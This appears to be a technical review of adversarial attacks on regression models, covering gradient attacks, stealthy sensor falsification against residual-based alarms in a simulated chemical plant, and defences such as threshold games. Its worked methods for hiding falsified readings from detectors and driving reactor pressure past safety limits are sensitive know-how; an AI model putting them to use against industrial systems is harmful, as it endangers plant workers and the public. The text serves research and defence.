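# Adversarial attacks on regression models in cyber-physical systems, autonomous driving and EEG decoding

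## How attacking a numerical prediction differs from attacking a class label

A regression model outputs one or more continuous numbers, such as a temperature or a steering angle, while a classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Both can fail under an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input that an attacker computes to make the output wrong. Research on these perturbations developed mainly around image classifiers, where an imperceptible change can turn one label into another. Regression got much less attention. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, found few earlier works on it, and Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, still called the subject understudied.

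In a chemical plant, a regression model can estimate the pressure in a reactor from other sensors' readings, and an alarm goes off when the measured pressure differs too much from the estimate. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) studied this kind of alarm in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*. An attacker who controls several sensors can report a pressure below the real one, which leads the controller to raise the real pressure. The attacker can also slightly change the other readings so that the estimate falls too and no alarm sounds.

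A neural network in a car can predict a steering angle from a camera image, and an attacker who alters the image could change a 2-degree correction into a 12-degree swerve. A model can also score how drowsy a driver is from an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A perturbation that lowers the score of a driver who is nodding off keeps the drowsiness warning from sounding.

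All of these attacks alter the input to a trained model. In training-data poisoning, the attacker instead adds corrupted points to the training set so that training produces an inaccurate model. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) examines this kind of attack on linear regression.

### Two ways to state the attack

Write f for the model, x for the clean input and δ for the perturbation. An attacker can pose either of two problems:

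- Largest change within a budget: choose δ to maximise |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Smallest perturbation for a given shift: choose δ to minimise ‖δ‖, subject to |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≥ t.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the perturbation's size, and the choice of norm reflects what the attacker can do. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, so an L∞ budget limits the change to each input, which suits an attacker who adds faint noise to every pixel. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For an attacker who controls only two of forty sensors but can change their readings a lot, the natural budget is the number of altered inputs.

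*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) uses the largest-change problem for regression, with squared distance from the correct output y instead of distance from f(x). It states the smallest-perturbation problem only for classifiers, where the perturbation must flip the label. A regression model has no label to flip, so the constraint uses the shift t instead. Researchers working on EEG decoders adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known attack on classifiers, in this way.

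An attacker can look for the largest output change within a given perturbation budget, or for the smallest perturbation that shifts the output by a given amount t. Both answers can be read from a single curve that plots the largest output change against the budget. The size of the smallest perturbation for a shift of t is the budget at which the curve first reaches t.

### Success without a boundary

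An attack on a classifier succeeds when it moves the input across the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that when an attacker can move any input by a distance of up to r, the classifier's excess error under attack is always between half the sum of two terms and the full sum. The first term is the probability that a randomly drawn input has a point with the other label within distance r. The second is the classifier's ordinary excess error, meaning its error rate above the best achievable without an attack. An input farther than r from the boundary adds nothing to the first term, however much the attack changes the classifier's internal scores.

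In regression, unlike classification, an attack changes the prediction a little for nearly every input. This difference also affects how to fit the model. To resist an attack of radius r, a regression estimator needs to average over neighbourhoods with a width of order r. Zhang and colleagues show that a classifier needs a width of order r^(1/(β+1)), where β measures how smooth the underlying function is. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, that is of order 0.1 instead of 0.01. The extra smoothing keeps the decision boundary from passing through regions where the data are dense.

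Balda and colleagues write that "there is no natural margin in regression tasks," so an analyst has to choose a success threshold, the smallest output change that counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose output changes by at least that much. It means very little without the threshold, because the same attack can have very different success rates under different thresholds. Suppose an attack shifts ten steering predictions by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 degrees. Its success rate is 100% with a threshold of 1 degree, 60% with 5 degrees and 10% with 10 degrees.

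Studies set thresholds in different ways. For driving models, Gupta and colleagues credit Deng and colleagues (2020) with an "adversarial threshold", an acceptable range of error around the original prediction. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) attacks models that rate the emotions in a piece of music, and uses the threshold as a stopping rule. The attack keeps changing the input until the mean squared error, or the average correlation between predicted and annotated emotions, reaches a preset limit, or until it runs out of iterations. A limit on the mean squared error is convenient for an experiment but has no obvious meaning for a listener. In a plant or a car, the threshold can correspond to a physical limit, such as the pressure a vessel tolerates or the angle at which a car leaves its lane.

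Regression errors also vary in size, so Nguyen and Raff point out that the average can fall either because the worst shifts get smaller or because large shifts get rarer. An operator who fears one bad event may care only about the worst shifts. Nguyen and Raff also plotted how far an attack moved the outputs of undefended models, and found no common shape among the distributions, some of which had one peak and some two.

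Numerical errors also have a direction. A pressure estimate that is too low causes different trouble from one that is too high, and the attacker usually wants one of them in particular. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov, 2025) describes an attack on a linear model that predicts path loss, the weakening of a radio signal between a base station and a user. An attacker wants this prediction to be too high, because inflated losses can make users lose their connection. The attack sets the direction of the error by controlling the sign of the gradient, and pushing the prediction upward raised the mean squared error from 38.51 to 51.40. The printed formula for the attack leaves out the original input, so these figures are better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

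### When the correct output moves too

Adding faint noise to a photograph of a cat doesn't change what it shows, so a perfect classifier would still label it a cat. A definition of an attack can require that the truth stay unchanged in this way. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) counts a perturbation as a "consistent" attack only if it changes the model's decision without changing the true score that determines the label.

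The provable defences available for classifiers at the time assumed that predictions should not change at all under small perturbations. Nguyen and Raff argue that this assumption is wrong for regression, and they saw no obvious way to carry those defences over. If the temperature in a reactor rises by half a degree, the pressure rises too, and a model whose output stayed the same would be a bad model. Ideally, a defence would penalise a change in the model's output only to the extent that it exceeds the change in the true function. The true function is unknown, so their own defence, a stability penalty during training, estimates the permissible change from neighbouring data points.

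Their experiments have the same difficulty. They score the attack against the original y, assuming that the perturbation has not meaningfully changed the true response, and they concede in a footnote that this assumption is "not absolutely true".

Whether a regression model's prediction should stay the same under a perturbation depends on the input. Faint noise in a camera image doesn't change the road, so the predicted steering angle should ideally not change either. Falsified sensor readings are harder to deal with. They leave the plant as it was, so the old value is still correct and the operator's loss is the prediction's distance from it. But a real change in the plant could have produced the same readings, and the model should respond to a real change. A model completely insensitive to the perturbation would protect the operator from the attack, but it would also miss real changes and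 so be useless for its job.

### A linear model worked through

Most of this can be stated exactly for a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, which has one weight for each feature. A perturbation δ shifts the output by w·δ, whatever the value of x.

If each feature can change by at most ε, the attacker shifts the prediction most by moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each feature then contributes ε|wᵢ|, for a total shift of ε‖w‖₁. To reach a shift t with the smallest L2 perturbation, the attacker uses δ = t·w/‖w‖₂², which points along w and has length |t|/‖w‖₂.

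With 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, and ε = 0.01, no single feature can move the output by more than 0.0001, but together they can move it by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Random noise that adds either +0.01 or −0.01 to each feature with equal probability mostly cancels out, and its effect on the output has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂ = 0.01 × 0.316, or about 0.003. The attack therefore moves the output about thirty times as far as typical noise does, although it changes no feature by more than the noise does. For n equal weights this ratio is √n, so it grows with the number of inputs. Testing a model with random noise therefore reveals little about its behaviour under attack.

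An attacker who can change only one of the 1,000 features would have to change it by 10 to get the same shift of 0.1, so a system can be vulnerable under one kind of perturbation budget but robust under another.

In the same example, the error an attack can add depends on whether the inputs really change or only their readings do. Suppose the correct output is also linear, with weights w*. If the inputs really change by δ, the model's error changes by (w − w*)·δ, which is at most ε‖w − w*‖₁. This is zero for a perfect model, where w = w*. If the attacker only falsifies the readings, the correct output stays the same and the error can grow by as much as ε‖w‖₁, even for a perfect model. With the numbers above, that is 0.1, and better training data would not reduce it.

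Neural networks are roughly linear close to a given input, with the gradient ∇f(x) in place of w, and the standard attacks rely on this approximation.

### Gradient attacks on squared error

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes the gradient of a loss L with respect to the input and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient and clipping every feature to an allowed range around its original value after each one. Nguyen and Raff used ten steps of 0.025 and a range of ±0.1 on normalised inputs.

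For a classifier the loss is usually cross-entropy, which penalises low confidence in the right label. For regression it is usually the squared error, L = (f(x) − y)², and its gradient is

∇L = 2(f(x) − y) ∇f(x)

The gradient of the squared error contains the factor f(x) − y, which causes a problem when the attacker has no true value y and uses the model's own clean output instead. The factor is then zero at the start, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. PGD also leaves it unchanged, however many steps it takes, because every step starts from the same point. Balda and colleagues solved this by starting from a random point inside the perturbation budget, where the output already differs slightly from y. The attack then pushes the output further in whichever direction the random start moved it. An attacker who wants to choose the direction can maximize or minimize f(x)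 instead of using the squared error.

When y is the true value, FGSM reduces to x̃ = x + ε · sign(f(x) − y) · sign(∇f(x)), so it pushes each prediction further in the direction of its existing error. If the model predicts 5.2, the true value is 5.0 and the budget allows a shift of 0.4, the attack pushes the prediction up to 5.6, an error of 0.6. Shifting it down to 4.8 would have given an error of only 0.2. This is the right way to make the squared error large, at least for a linear model. But it can misrepresent an attacker's goal, because someone who wants a low pressure reading wants it low whether or not the model was overestimating.

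Squared error also combines the effect of the attack with the model's existing error. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared error if the original prediction was exactly right, but 0.21 if it was already off by 1 in the same direction. Gupta and colleagues separate the two effects by reporting the attacked output's distance from both the true value and the clean output.

*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who sees the true output y before choosing the perturbation from one who has only partial knowledge of how outputs depend on inputs. The first assumption may be unrealistic in a running plant or car, where the true value is often unknown and a model is used to estimate it.

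On small networks, the single-step attack FGSM can raise the error almost as much as the multi-step attack PGD. Nguyen and Raff trained networks with one hidden layer on public datasets. On Boston house prices, measured in thousands of dollars, the mean squared error of the undefended network rose from 14.7 to 48.3 under FGSM and 48.9 under PGD, which means the typical error rose from about $3,800 to about $7,000. On a dataset that locates CT images along the body, the mean squared error rose from 94 to 516 under FGSM and 522 under PGD. On murder counts in American communities, it rose by only about 9%, but it was already very large without an attack.

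### Attacks built on the Jacobian

Many regression models have several outputs, each with its own gradient. The Jacobian J collects these gradients in a matrix that shows how fast each output changes with each input. Balda and colleagues approximate f(x + δ) by f(x) + Jδ and assume that the clean prediction is about right, y ≈ f(x). The attack then searches for the δ within the budget that maximizes ‖Jδ‖₂.

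How hard it is to find the most damaging perturbation depends on the norm that limits its size. Under an L2 limit, the best perturbation follows the direction that J stretches most, which is the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ. Under an L1 limit, the attacker changes only the input whose column in J is longest, which for a grey-scale image is a single-pixel attack. Under an L∞ limit the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Balda and colleagues use a greedy method for this case. They sort the inputs by influence, change the first by +ε, and then change each later input by +ε or −ε, whichever adds to the effect accumulated so far. If the model has only one output, J is a single row and ε · sign(∇f) solves the linearised L∞ problem exactly.

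Storing J can be impossible. For a network that maps colour images of 680 × 480 pixels to images of the same size, J has around 8 × 10¹¹ entries. Their alternative linearises the loss, which needs only one gradient per step, and they repeat this several times from slightly randomised points. They tested both versions on autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and on a network that colours grey images. The autoencoder for handwritten digits removed random noise but not adversarial noise. The one for small colour photographs resisted single-pixel attacks but was more vulnerable when the attack altered 100 pixels, a little under a tenth of the image. The colouring network was the most fragile. Repeating the linearisation lowered its output quality by more than 10 decibels, which means the squared error rose more than tenfold.

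Gupta and colleagues apply the Jacobian to tabular data instead of images. They scale the perturbation by how much each input normally varies and solve the linearised problem in closed form for several pairs of norms. If ê solves the linearised problem, so does −ê, but the two can have different effects on the real network because it is not linear. The attack therefore runs the network with each perturbation and keeps the one that puts the prediction further from the true value. FGSM instead takes the direction from the existing error.

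They compared the attack with random noise of the same L2 size on three public datasets and an industrial one, where the network refines estimates of flight arrival times. The table gives their results for a budget of 0.1, with random ±1 noise scaled to that budget. The rows can't be compared because the outputs have different scales.

| Dataset | Error, clean input | Error, random noise | Error, attack | Output shift, random noise | Output shift, attack |
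|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.0103 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 |
| Wine quality | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.043 | 0.12 |
| Abalone age | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Flight arrival | 0.0092 | 0.0096 | 0.0209 | 0.0027 | 0.0118 |

Noise hardly changes the error on any dataset, while the attack more than doubles it for flight arrivals. The attack shifts the output about three to fourteen times as much as noise does. The abalone data have just eight input variables, so the √n from the linear example is only a rough guide.

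The method can also leave chosen inputs unchanged. This is useful for tabular data, where a changed airline name or aircraft category would be easy to spot. Attacks on a subset of inputs shifted the output almost as far as attacks on all of them, and slightly further on the wine data. A final round of gradient steps improved Gupta and colleagues' attack only marginally, much as PGD improved little on FGSM in Nguyen and Raff's experiments. Repetition mattered a great deal for the colouring network, which is a far deeper model.

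### What the attacker has to know

To compute a gradient, an attacker needs white-box access, which means knowing the model's architecture and parameters. Nguyen and Raff assume the attacker also has the training data. That is sensible for a stress test, but an outsider would probably have less access.

In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's parameters. If they can still send inputs and read the outputs, a regression model is easier to attack than a classifier. They can estimate one component of the gradient by changing one feature slightly and dividing the change in the output by the change in the feature. For a linear model with n features, they can recover every weight and the constant b from n + 1 exact outputs. If a classifier returns only a label, its output does not change until an input crosses the decision boundary, so the attacker learns nothing from this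 method before then.

An attacker who cannot query the target model can compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. How well it does is called its transferability. A transferred perturbation either changes a classifier's label or fails, but it can partly succeed against a regression model by shifting the prediction less than the attacker intended.

In the earlier example with 1,000 weights of 0.01, the attacker's substitute model might have the right sign for only 80% of the weights. The features with the right sign then push the output up by 0.08 and the others pull it down by 0.02, so the output shifts by 0.06 instead of 0.1. The attack transfers if the success threshold is 0.05 but fails if it is 0.08, a threshold the attacker would have met with full knowledge of the weights. If the substitute has half of the signs wrong, the attack does not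 move the output at all.

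## Sensor manipulation in a simulated chemical plant

An attacker who can falsify a reactor's pressure reading can push the reactor past its safety limit without tampering with the controller. The best-known attack on industrial equipment, the Stuxnet worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, relied heavily on corrupted sensor readings. Ghafouri and colleagues start from this case in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* and examine how well checking a plant's important readings against the others protects it.

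In this setting, the regression model's predictions only determine whether an alarm sounds, so a wrong prediction helps an attacker only if it keeps a false sensor reading from setting off the alarm.

### Predicting each sensor from the others

Write yₛ for the reading of sensor s and y₋ₛ for the readings of all the other sensors. A model fₛ, trained on data from normal operation, predicts yₛ from y₋ₛ. The residual is the gap between the reading and the prediction:

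rₛ = |yₛ − fₛ(y₋ₛ)|

An alarm sounds when rₛ exceeds the detection threshold τₛ. Each monitored sensor has its own model and threshold. The models can use any regression method and can also take other inputs, such as the controller's commands to valves.

To pass this check, an attacker who controls the pressure sensor has to keep the false pressure within τₛ of the predicted pressure. The false reading is also an input to the models for other sensors and can set off an alarm at a sensor the attacker never touched, so the attacker has to evade detection by all the models at once.

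*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines a stealthy attack as one that never triggers the alarm. It also lists several other rules for turning residuals into alarms. One of them, the CUSUM detector, adds up residuals over time, so a long run of moderate residuals eventually triggers it. The rule above treats every moment separately, so an attacker can hold a residual just below its threshold for hours without triggering an alarm, even though this would hardly ever happen in normal operation.

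### The attacker's problem

Ghafouri and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the plant, the models and the thresholds, and who can falsify up to B sensors. Write ỹ for the readings after the attack and c for the critical sensor that the attacker wants to lower. The attacker chooses ỹ to minimise ỹ_c, subject to three constraints:

- Stealth: |ỹₛ − fₛ(ỹ₋ₛ)| ≤ τₛ for every sensor that has an alarm.
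- Per-sensor limits: |ỹₛ − yₛ| ≤ ηₛ for every sensor.
- Budget: at most B readings differ from their true values.

The per-sensor limit ηₛ represents simpler checks on a single sensor, such as an alarm for readings far outside its usual range. Without such checks, ηₛ is infinite. The attacker solves the problem for each critical sensor and attacks the one that gives the best result. To raise a reading instead, the attacker maximises ỹ_c.

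An attack on a pressure sensor should count as successful if it falsifies the reading by more than the plant's safety margin. If the falsified reading is too low and the controller always brings it back to the set value, the real pressure settles above that value by the amount of the falsification. A reactor that normally runs 200 kPa below its safety limit would therefore stay within that limit under a falsification of 150 kPa but exceed it under one of 250 kPa.

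### Three sensors worked through

Suppose three sensors all read 10, each sensor's model predicts its reading as the mean of the other two, and every threshold is 1. The attacker wants to make the reading of sensor 1 as low as possible.

If only sensor 1 is compromised, its predicted value stays at 10, so its reading can fall to 9. The predicted values for the other two sensors drop to 9.5, so their residuals are 0.5 and raise no alarm.

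Suppose an attacker controls sensors 1 and 2 and lowers their readings by a and b. The prediction for sensor 1 falls by b/2, so the attacker needs a − b/2 ≤ 1 to avoid an alarm. Sensor 3 still correctly reads 10, but its prediction falls by (a + b)/2, so the attacker also needs a + b ≤ 2. The largest a that meets both conditions is 4/3, with b = 2/3. Without an alarm on sensor 3, the attacker could lower both readings by 2, so that alarm reduces the maximum change to sensor 1 by a third.

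An attacker who compromises all three sensors can lower every reading by the same amount. Every prediction then falls by that amount, so the residuals stay at zero and only the per-sensor limits stop the attack. The models describe how the readings relate to each other, so they cannot detect a change that preserves those relations.

| Sensors compromised | Readings after the attack | Fall, thresholds of 1 | Fall, thresholds of 0.5 |
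|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9, 10, 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two | 8.67, 9.33, 10 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| All three | any three equal values | unlimited | unlimited |

The readings in the table are for thresholds of 1, and halving the thresholds halves both finite falls. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) derives a similar relation for detectors that estimate a plant's state over time, in which the attack's impact decreases linearly as the threshold decreases.

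### Computing the attack

If the detectors are linear and the attacker has already decided which sensors to falsify, the remaining constraints are linear, and a linear program quickly finds the best false readings. Choosing the sensors is harder because there are about 750,000 ways to choose 5 sensors out of 41, and more than a billion ways to choose 10.

Ghafouri and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard. They show that a fast method for solving it could also decide whether a network contains k nodes with no links between them, which is known to be NP-hard. The proof uses artificial predictors that count the sensors with non-zero readings and drop to zero if any two of those sensors are linked, so it doesn't cover linear detectors. In slides from October 2018, they claim that the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression. This is plausible because finding a solution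 with few non-zero entries to a set of linear equations is NP-hard in general, but their published proof does not establish it.

For linear detectors they turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables have to be whole numbers. Each sensor gets a switch αₛ, equal to 1 if the attacker falsifies it and 0 if not. With δₛ for the change in the reading and M for a very large number, the constraint

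−Mαₛ ≤ δₛ ≤ Mαₛ

forces δₛ to be zero wherever the switch is off. The budget becomes Σαₛ ≤ B, and each stealth constraint splits into two linear inequalities, one for each sign of the residual. The paper prints only the upper half, δₛ ≤ Mαₛ. Taken literally, this would let the attacker lower readings without using any of the budget, so it is presumably a slip. The new form doesn't remove the difficulty in principle, but standard solvers can often find exact solutions to programs of this size.

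Neural detectors make the stealth constraints non-linear. The attack then works in small steps:

1. Replace each network with its linear approximation at the current readings.
2. Solve the mixed-integer program for these approximations, with the extra condition that no reading moves by more than ε from its current value.
3. Run the real networks on the solution. If any residual exceeds its threshold, halve ε and return to step 2.
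4. Otherwise, take the solution as the new current readings and return to step 1.

The process ends after a set number of rounds or when ε becomes too small. Step 3 guarantees that the attack is stealthy against the real networks, but the attack may not be the largest possible, because small steps can end at a local optimum. The same method works against an ensemble that averages a linear model and a neural network, using the average of the linear model's weights and the linearised network's weights.

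### The Tennessee-Eastman experiment

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the attack on the Tennessee-Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. Four gases react to form two liquid products and a by-product, releasing heat (*Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process*, 2023). The plant has five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a separator that divides vapour from liquid, a compressor that recycles gas, and a stripper that purifies the product. Engineers have used it for decades to compare control and monitoring methods, and *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still calls it the de facto benchmark.

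The simulation has 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables, which are the settings a controller can change. Safety limits apply to five critical sensors: the pressure, temperature and liquid level of the reactor, and the liquid levels of the separator and the stripper. In one run, Ghafouri and colleagues started a sensor attack after half an hour. Two hours later, the reactor pressure was above 3,000 kPa, an unsafe level that they say could make the reactor explode.

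They present this run before introducing the detectors and don't say whether the attack would have set off an alarm. Their later results on stealthy attacks measure how far an attacker can move a reading, but not the real pressure that results. The experiments therefore show separately that falsified readings can drive the plant past its limit and that an attacker can falsify readings without setting off an alarm, but they don't clearly show both in the same run.

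The detectors' training data cover 72 hours of simulated normal operation from each of 20 starting states. Each run has 7,200 time steps, for a total of 144,000, and each step has 53 values. Only the five critical sensors have detectors. Each detector predicts its sensor's reading from the 36 non-critical sensors and the nine control inputs that vary. The neural networks are small, with two to four hidden layers of 10 to 20 units.

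An attacker can exploit this design because the non-critical sensors have no alarms. Suppose the detectors are linear, and the attacker compromises one critical sensor and five non-critical ones. The changes to the five non-critical readings must leave the other four critical predictions unchanged, which gives four equations in five unknowns. Unless the weights are specially arranged, some combination of changes satisfies all four equations and still moves the fifth prediction, and the attacker can scale it up. Compromising six of the 41 sensors is then enough to lower a critical reading as far as the per-sensor limits allow. Ghafouri and colleagues don't state what limits they used, although the size of the attack depends heavily on them. The need for only six sensors is worrying if, as Anand and colleagues assume in their review, the number of components an attacker has to compromise is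 a proxy for how likely an attack is.

The attack moved the stripper level the most and the reactor temperature the least. The neural networks predicted the sensor readings more accurately than linear regression on both training and test data, but they were also more vulnerable, often significantly. The ensembles also tended to be more vulnerable than linear regression, although Ghafouri and colleagues had included them because earlier work suggested that combining models improves robustness.

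The true gap between linear and neural detectors could be even wider, because the paper's solution for linear detectors is exact, while its attack on neural ones may fall short of the best solution. The paper doesn't say how the thresholds were set for this comparison. If both kinds of detector had the same thresholds, or if the more accurate networks had lower ones, the difference must come from how far the falsified inputs moved the predictions.

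A likely reason is that accuracy on normal data is a poor measure of how a model responds to falsified data. In normal operation, many readings rise and fall together. An attacker can lower one reading while leaving a closely related one unchanged. The training data may never contain this combination, and training does not ensure that the network responds sensibly to it.

The ranking can't hold for every attacker, though. Ghafouri and colleagues used a network with tanh units, which has a bounded output, so falsified inputs can shift its prediction by only a limited amount. Linear predictions are unbounded, so the linear detectors would be weaker if six sensors were compromised and there were no per-sensor limits.

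### Choosing thresholds as a game

The simplest defence is to lower the thresholds, which forces false readings to stay closer to the predictions but also produces more false alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the total number of false alarms about the same and redistributes them among the sensors.

They describe the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. The defender sets the thresholds, and the attacker, who knows them, launches the most damaging stealthy attack. The defender wants to minimise the attack's impact on the worst-affected critical sensor, while the number of false alarms may exceed that of a baseline detector by at most a fixed amount γ. Their algorithm looks for good thresholds as follows:

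1. Compute the best stealthy attack against the current thresholds.
2. Lower the threshold of the critical sensor on which the attack has the most impact, and count the extra false alarms.
3. Raise the threshold of the sensor with the least impact until it produces that many fewer false alarms.
4. Compute the attack again. If the worst impact has grown, go back to the previous thresholds and try a smaller change.

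In the three-sensor example, suppose only sensor 1 is critical and the defender lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.5. An attacker who controls two sensors can then lower sensor 1's reading by up to 1 instead of 1.33. If the defender raises the other two thresholds to 1.25 to offset the extra false alarms, the attacker can lower the reading by up to 1.17. Part of the benefit is lost because the alarms on the other sensors also limit the attack.

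Ghafouri and colleagues started from a baseline of one false alarm per hour across all detectors. The algorithm first lowered the threshold for the stripper level and raised the one for the reactor temperature. The final thresholds significantly reduced the impact of the attack without increasing the total number of false alarms.

The defender's gain from this approach depends on how the residuals are distributed. An hour has 100 time steps, so one false alarm per hour is a rate of 1%, or 0.2% for each of five detectors. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, a rate of 0.2% puts the threshold at 3.09 standard deviations. Even if the defender switched off four detectors and gave the fifth the full 1%, its threshold would drop only to 2.58 standard deviations, or by 17%. Halving the threshold from 3.09 would make that detector alone raise about 12 false alarms an hour. If large residuals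 are more common than a normal distribution implies, lowering a threshold adds proportionally fewer false alarms, so the defender can lower it further.

There may also be room to lower the threshold if it was originally very cautious. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* starts from a threshold high enough to rule out false alarms. In simulations of 1,000 randomly drawn systems, with a state estimator designed to resist attacks, this threshold could often be lowered by a quarter without significantly increasing the false alarm rate.

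The algorithm is a heuristic, so it may miss better thresholds. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) report that, in earlier work on a related game, they proved that an optimal fixed threshold exists against stealthy attacks and found conditions under which it is unique. Ghafouri and colleagues tested their defence only on linear detectors, not on the more vulnerable neural ones, for which the algorithm would have to rely on an attack that may not be the strongest.

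Another weakness is how the algorithm measures damage. It compares how far an attack can move a liquid level with how far it can move a temperature, so the result depends on the scale used for each. It also does not account for how close each quantity is to its safety limit. A small false change in temperature could be more dangerous than a large one in the stripper level, yet the algorithm loosened the alarm on the reactor temperature. A defender could correct this by dividing each shift by the sensor's safety margin.

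### Attackers who know less

Few real attackers would know every model and threshold in a plant, but Anand and colleagues note that much of the literature assumes full knowledge because it gives a useful worst case. This makes sense for choosing thresholds, because if the best-informed attacker can move a reading by at most 10 kPa undetected, a less informed one with the same access can't exceed that limit without being detected.

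An attacker doesn't always need full knowledge. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) presents attacks that evade some detectors without any knowledge of the physical process. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), which covers water plants, includes attackers who cannot query the detector. The attacker in the Tennessee-Eastman experiment can falsify sensor readings but not the commands sent to the equipment. According to Anand and colleagues, an attacker who controls both and fully knows a linear system can launch a provably undetectable attack.

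A defender can also keep the attacker uncertain by switching at random between several thresholds, as Umsonst and colleagues propose. The attacker knows the possible thresholds and how often each one applies, but not which is in force. In the earlier one-sensor example, suppose the threshold is either 1 or 2. Lowering the reading by 1 is always safe for the attacker. Lowering it by 2 works only while the threshold is 2. If that is the case less than half of the time, the expected gain is below 1, so the attacker does better to lower the reading by 1. The defender can therefore use the looser threshold almost half of the time, which causes fewer false alarms, and still limit the attacker to the same reduction as a permanent threshold of 1 would.

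Umsonst and colleagues calculate the best probabilities with a linear program and allow for a defender who is unsure what the attacker wants. They tested the method numerically on a system of four connected water tanks. The method assumes that a detected attack gains nothing, but an attacker who can do the damage before operators respond has little reason to settle for the smaller change. It also assumes that the attack ends before the next switch, which is reasonable if switching is expensive and therefore rare.

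### Changing the models as well as the thresholds

Threshold selection leaves the regression models unchanged, although the Tennessee-Eastman experiment suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. *Adversarial gaussian process regression in Sensor Networks* (Li, Koutsoukos and Vorobeychik, 2021), a later paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague, studies Gaussian process regression, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The alarm sounds when a reading falls outside a confidence interval around the prediction, and this interval widens when the model is less certain. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it may also help an attacker, who could widen the interval by falsifying the inputs to make the model less certain.

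Li and colleagues used the same simulated plant, with the reactor pressure as the target. Their defender chooses where to place the sensors and what confidence level to set for each, balancing the false alarm rate against the impact of the best stealthy attack. Placement could help in cases like the three-sensor example, where no threshold stops an attacker who controls all three sensors. A fourth sensor out of the attacker's reach would limit how far the attacker could lower the other readings.

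Another possible defence is to choose the models' weights with an attacker in mind. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) studies a game in which several defenders each train a linear model and an attacker then designs one set of false inputs against all of them. The attacker tries to bring every prediction close to a chosen target, but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the changes to the inputs. The exact game is hard to solve, so the researchers replace each defender's loss with an upper bound that includes a penalty on large weights. The simplified game has exactly one equilibrium in which all defenders choose the same weights, and it can be found by convex optimisation. In their experiments, models trained this way resisted attacks much better than ordinary regularised regression.

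Smaller weights would also make a plant's predictions harder to shift, since each falsified reading would have less effect. But the attacker in this game doesn't have to avoid an alarm. A plant operator would have to choose weights and thresholds together, because weights that are too small make the predictions less accurate, and less accurate predictions need higher thresholds to avoid false alarms.

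## Hiding attacks from detectors in water treatment plants

The detectors in the Tennessee-Eastman experiment estimate each critical reading from other readings taken at the same moment. Detectors for water plants often also use recent readings. A tank that was half full a second ago should still be about half full now, so an attacker's false readings have to agree with earlier readings as well as with each other. Researchers have still hidden attacks from such detectors. How well this works depends on what the attacker knows and which copy of the readings they can change.

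### From prediction error to alarm

A forecasting detector predicts the next readings from earlier ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) built an autoregressive one, which predicts a series from its own past values. It uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that carries information from one time step to the next.

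This detector adds up residuals, as a CUSUM detector does. It subtracts the average residual in normal operation and one standard deviation from each residual, sets any negative result to zero, and sums the results over the last ten steps. A second sum covers residuals in the other direction. The detector raises an alarm when either sum exceeds the sensor's detection threshold. If a level sensor's residuals normally average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, ten consecutive residuals of 1 mm produce the same sum as a single residual of 5.5 mm.

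A detector that forecasts sensor readings is vulnerable because the attacker may already have falsified the past readings it uses. Suppose a detector predicts that a tank's level will equal the last reading, and sounds an alarm if the next one differs by more than 1 mm. An attacker who raises the reading by 1 mm every second can make it 100 mm too high in 100 seconds without an alarm. A forecaster that also accounts for the water flowing in and out makes this harder.

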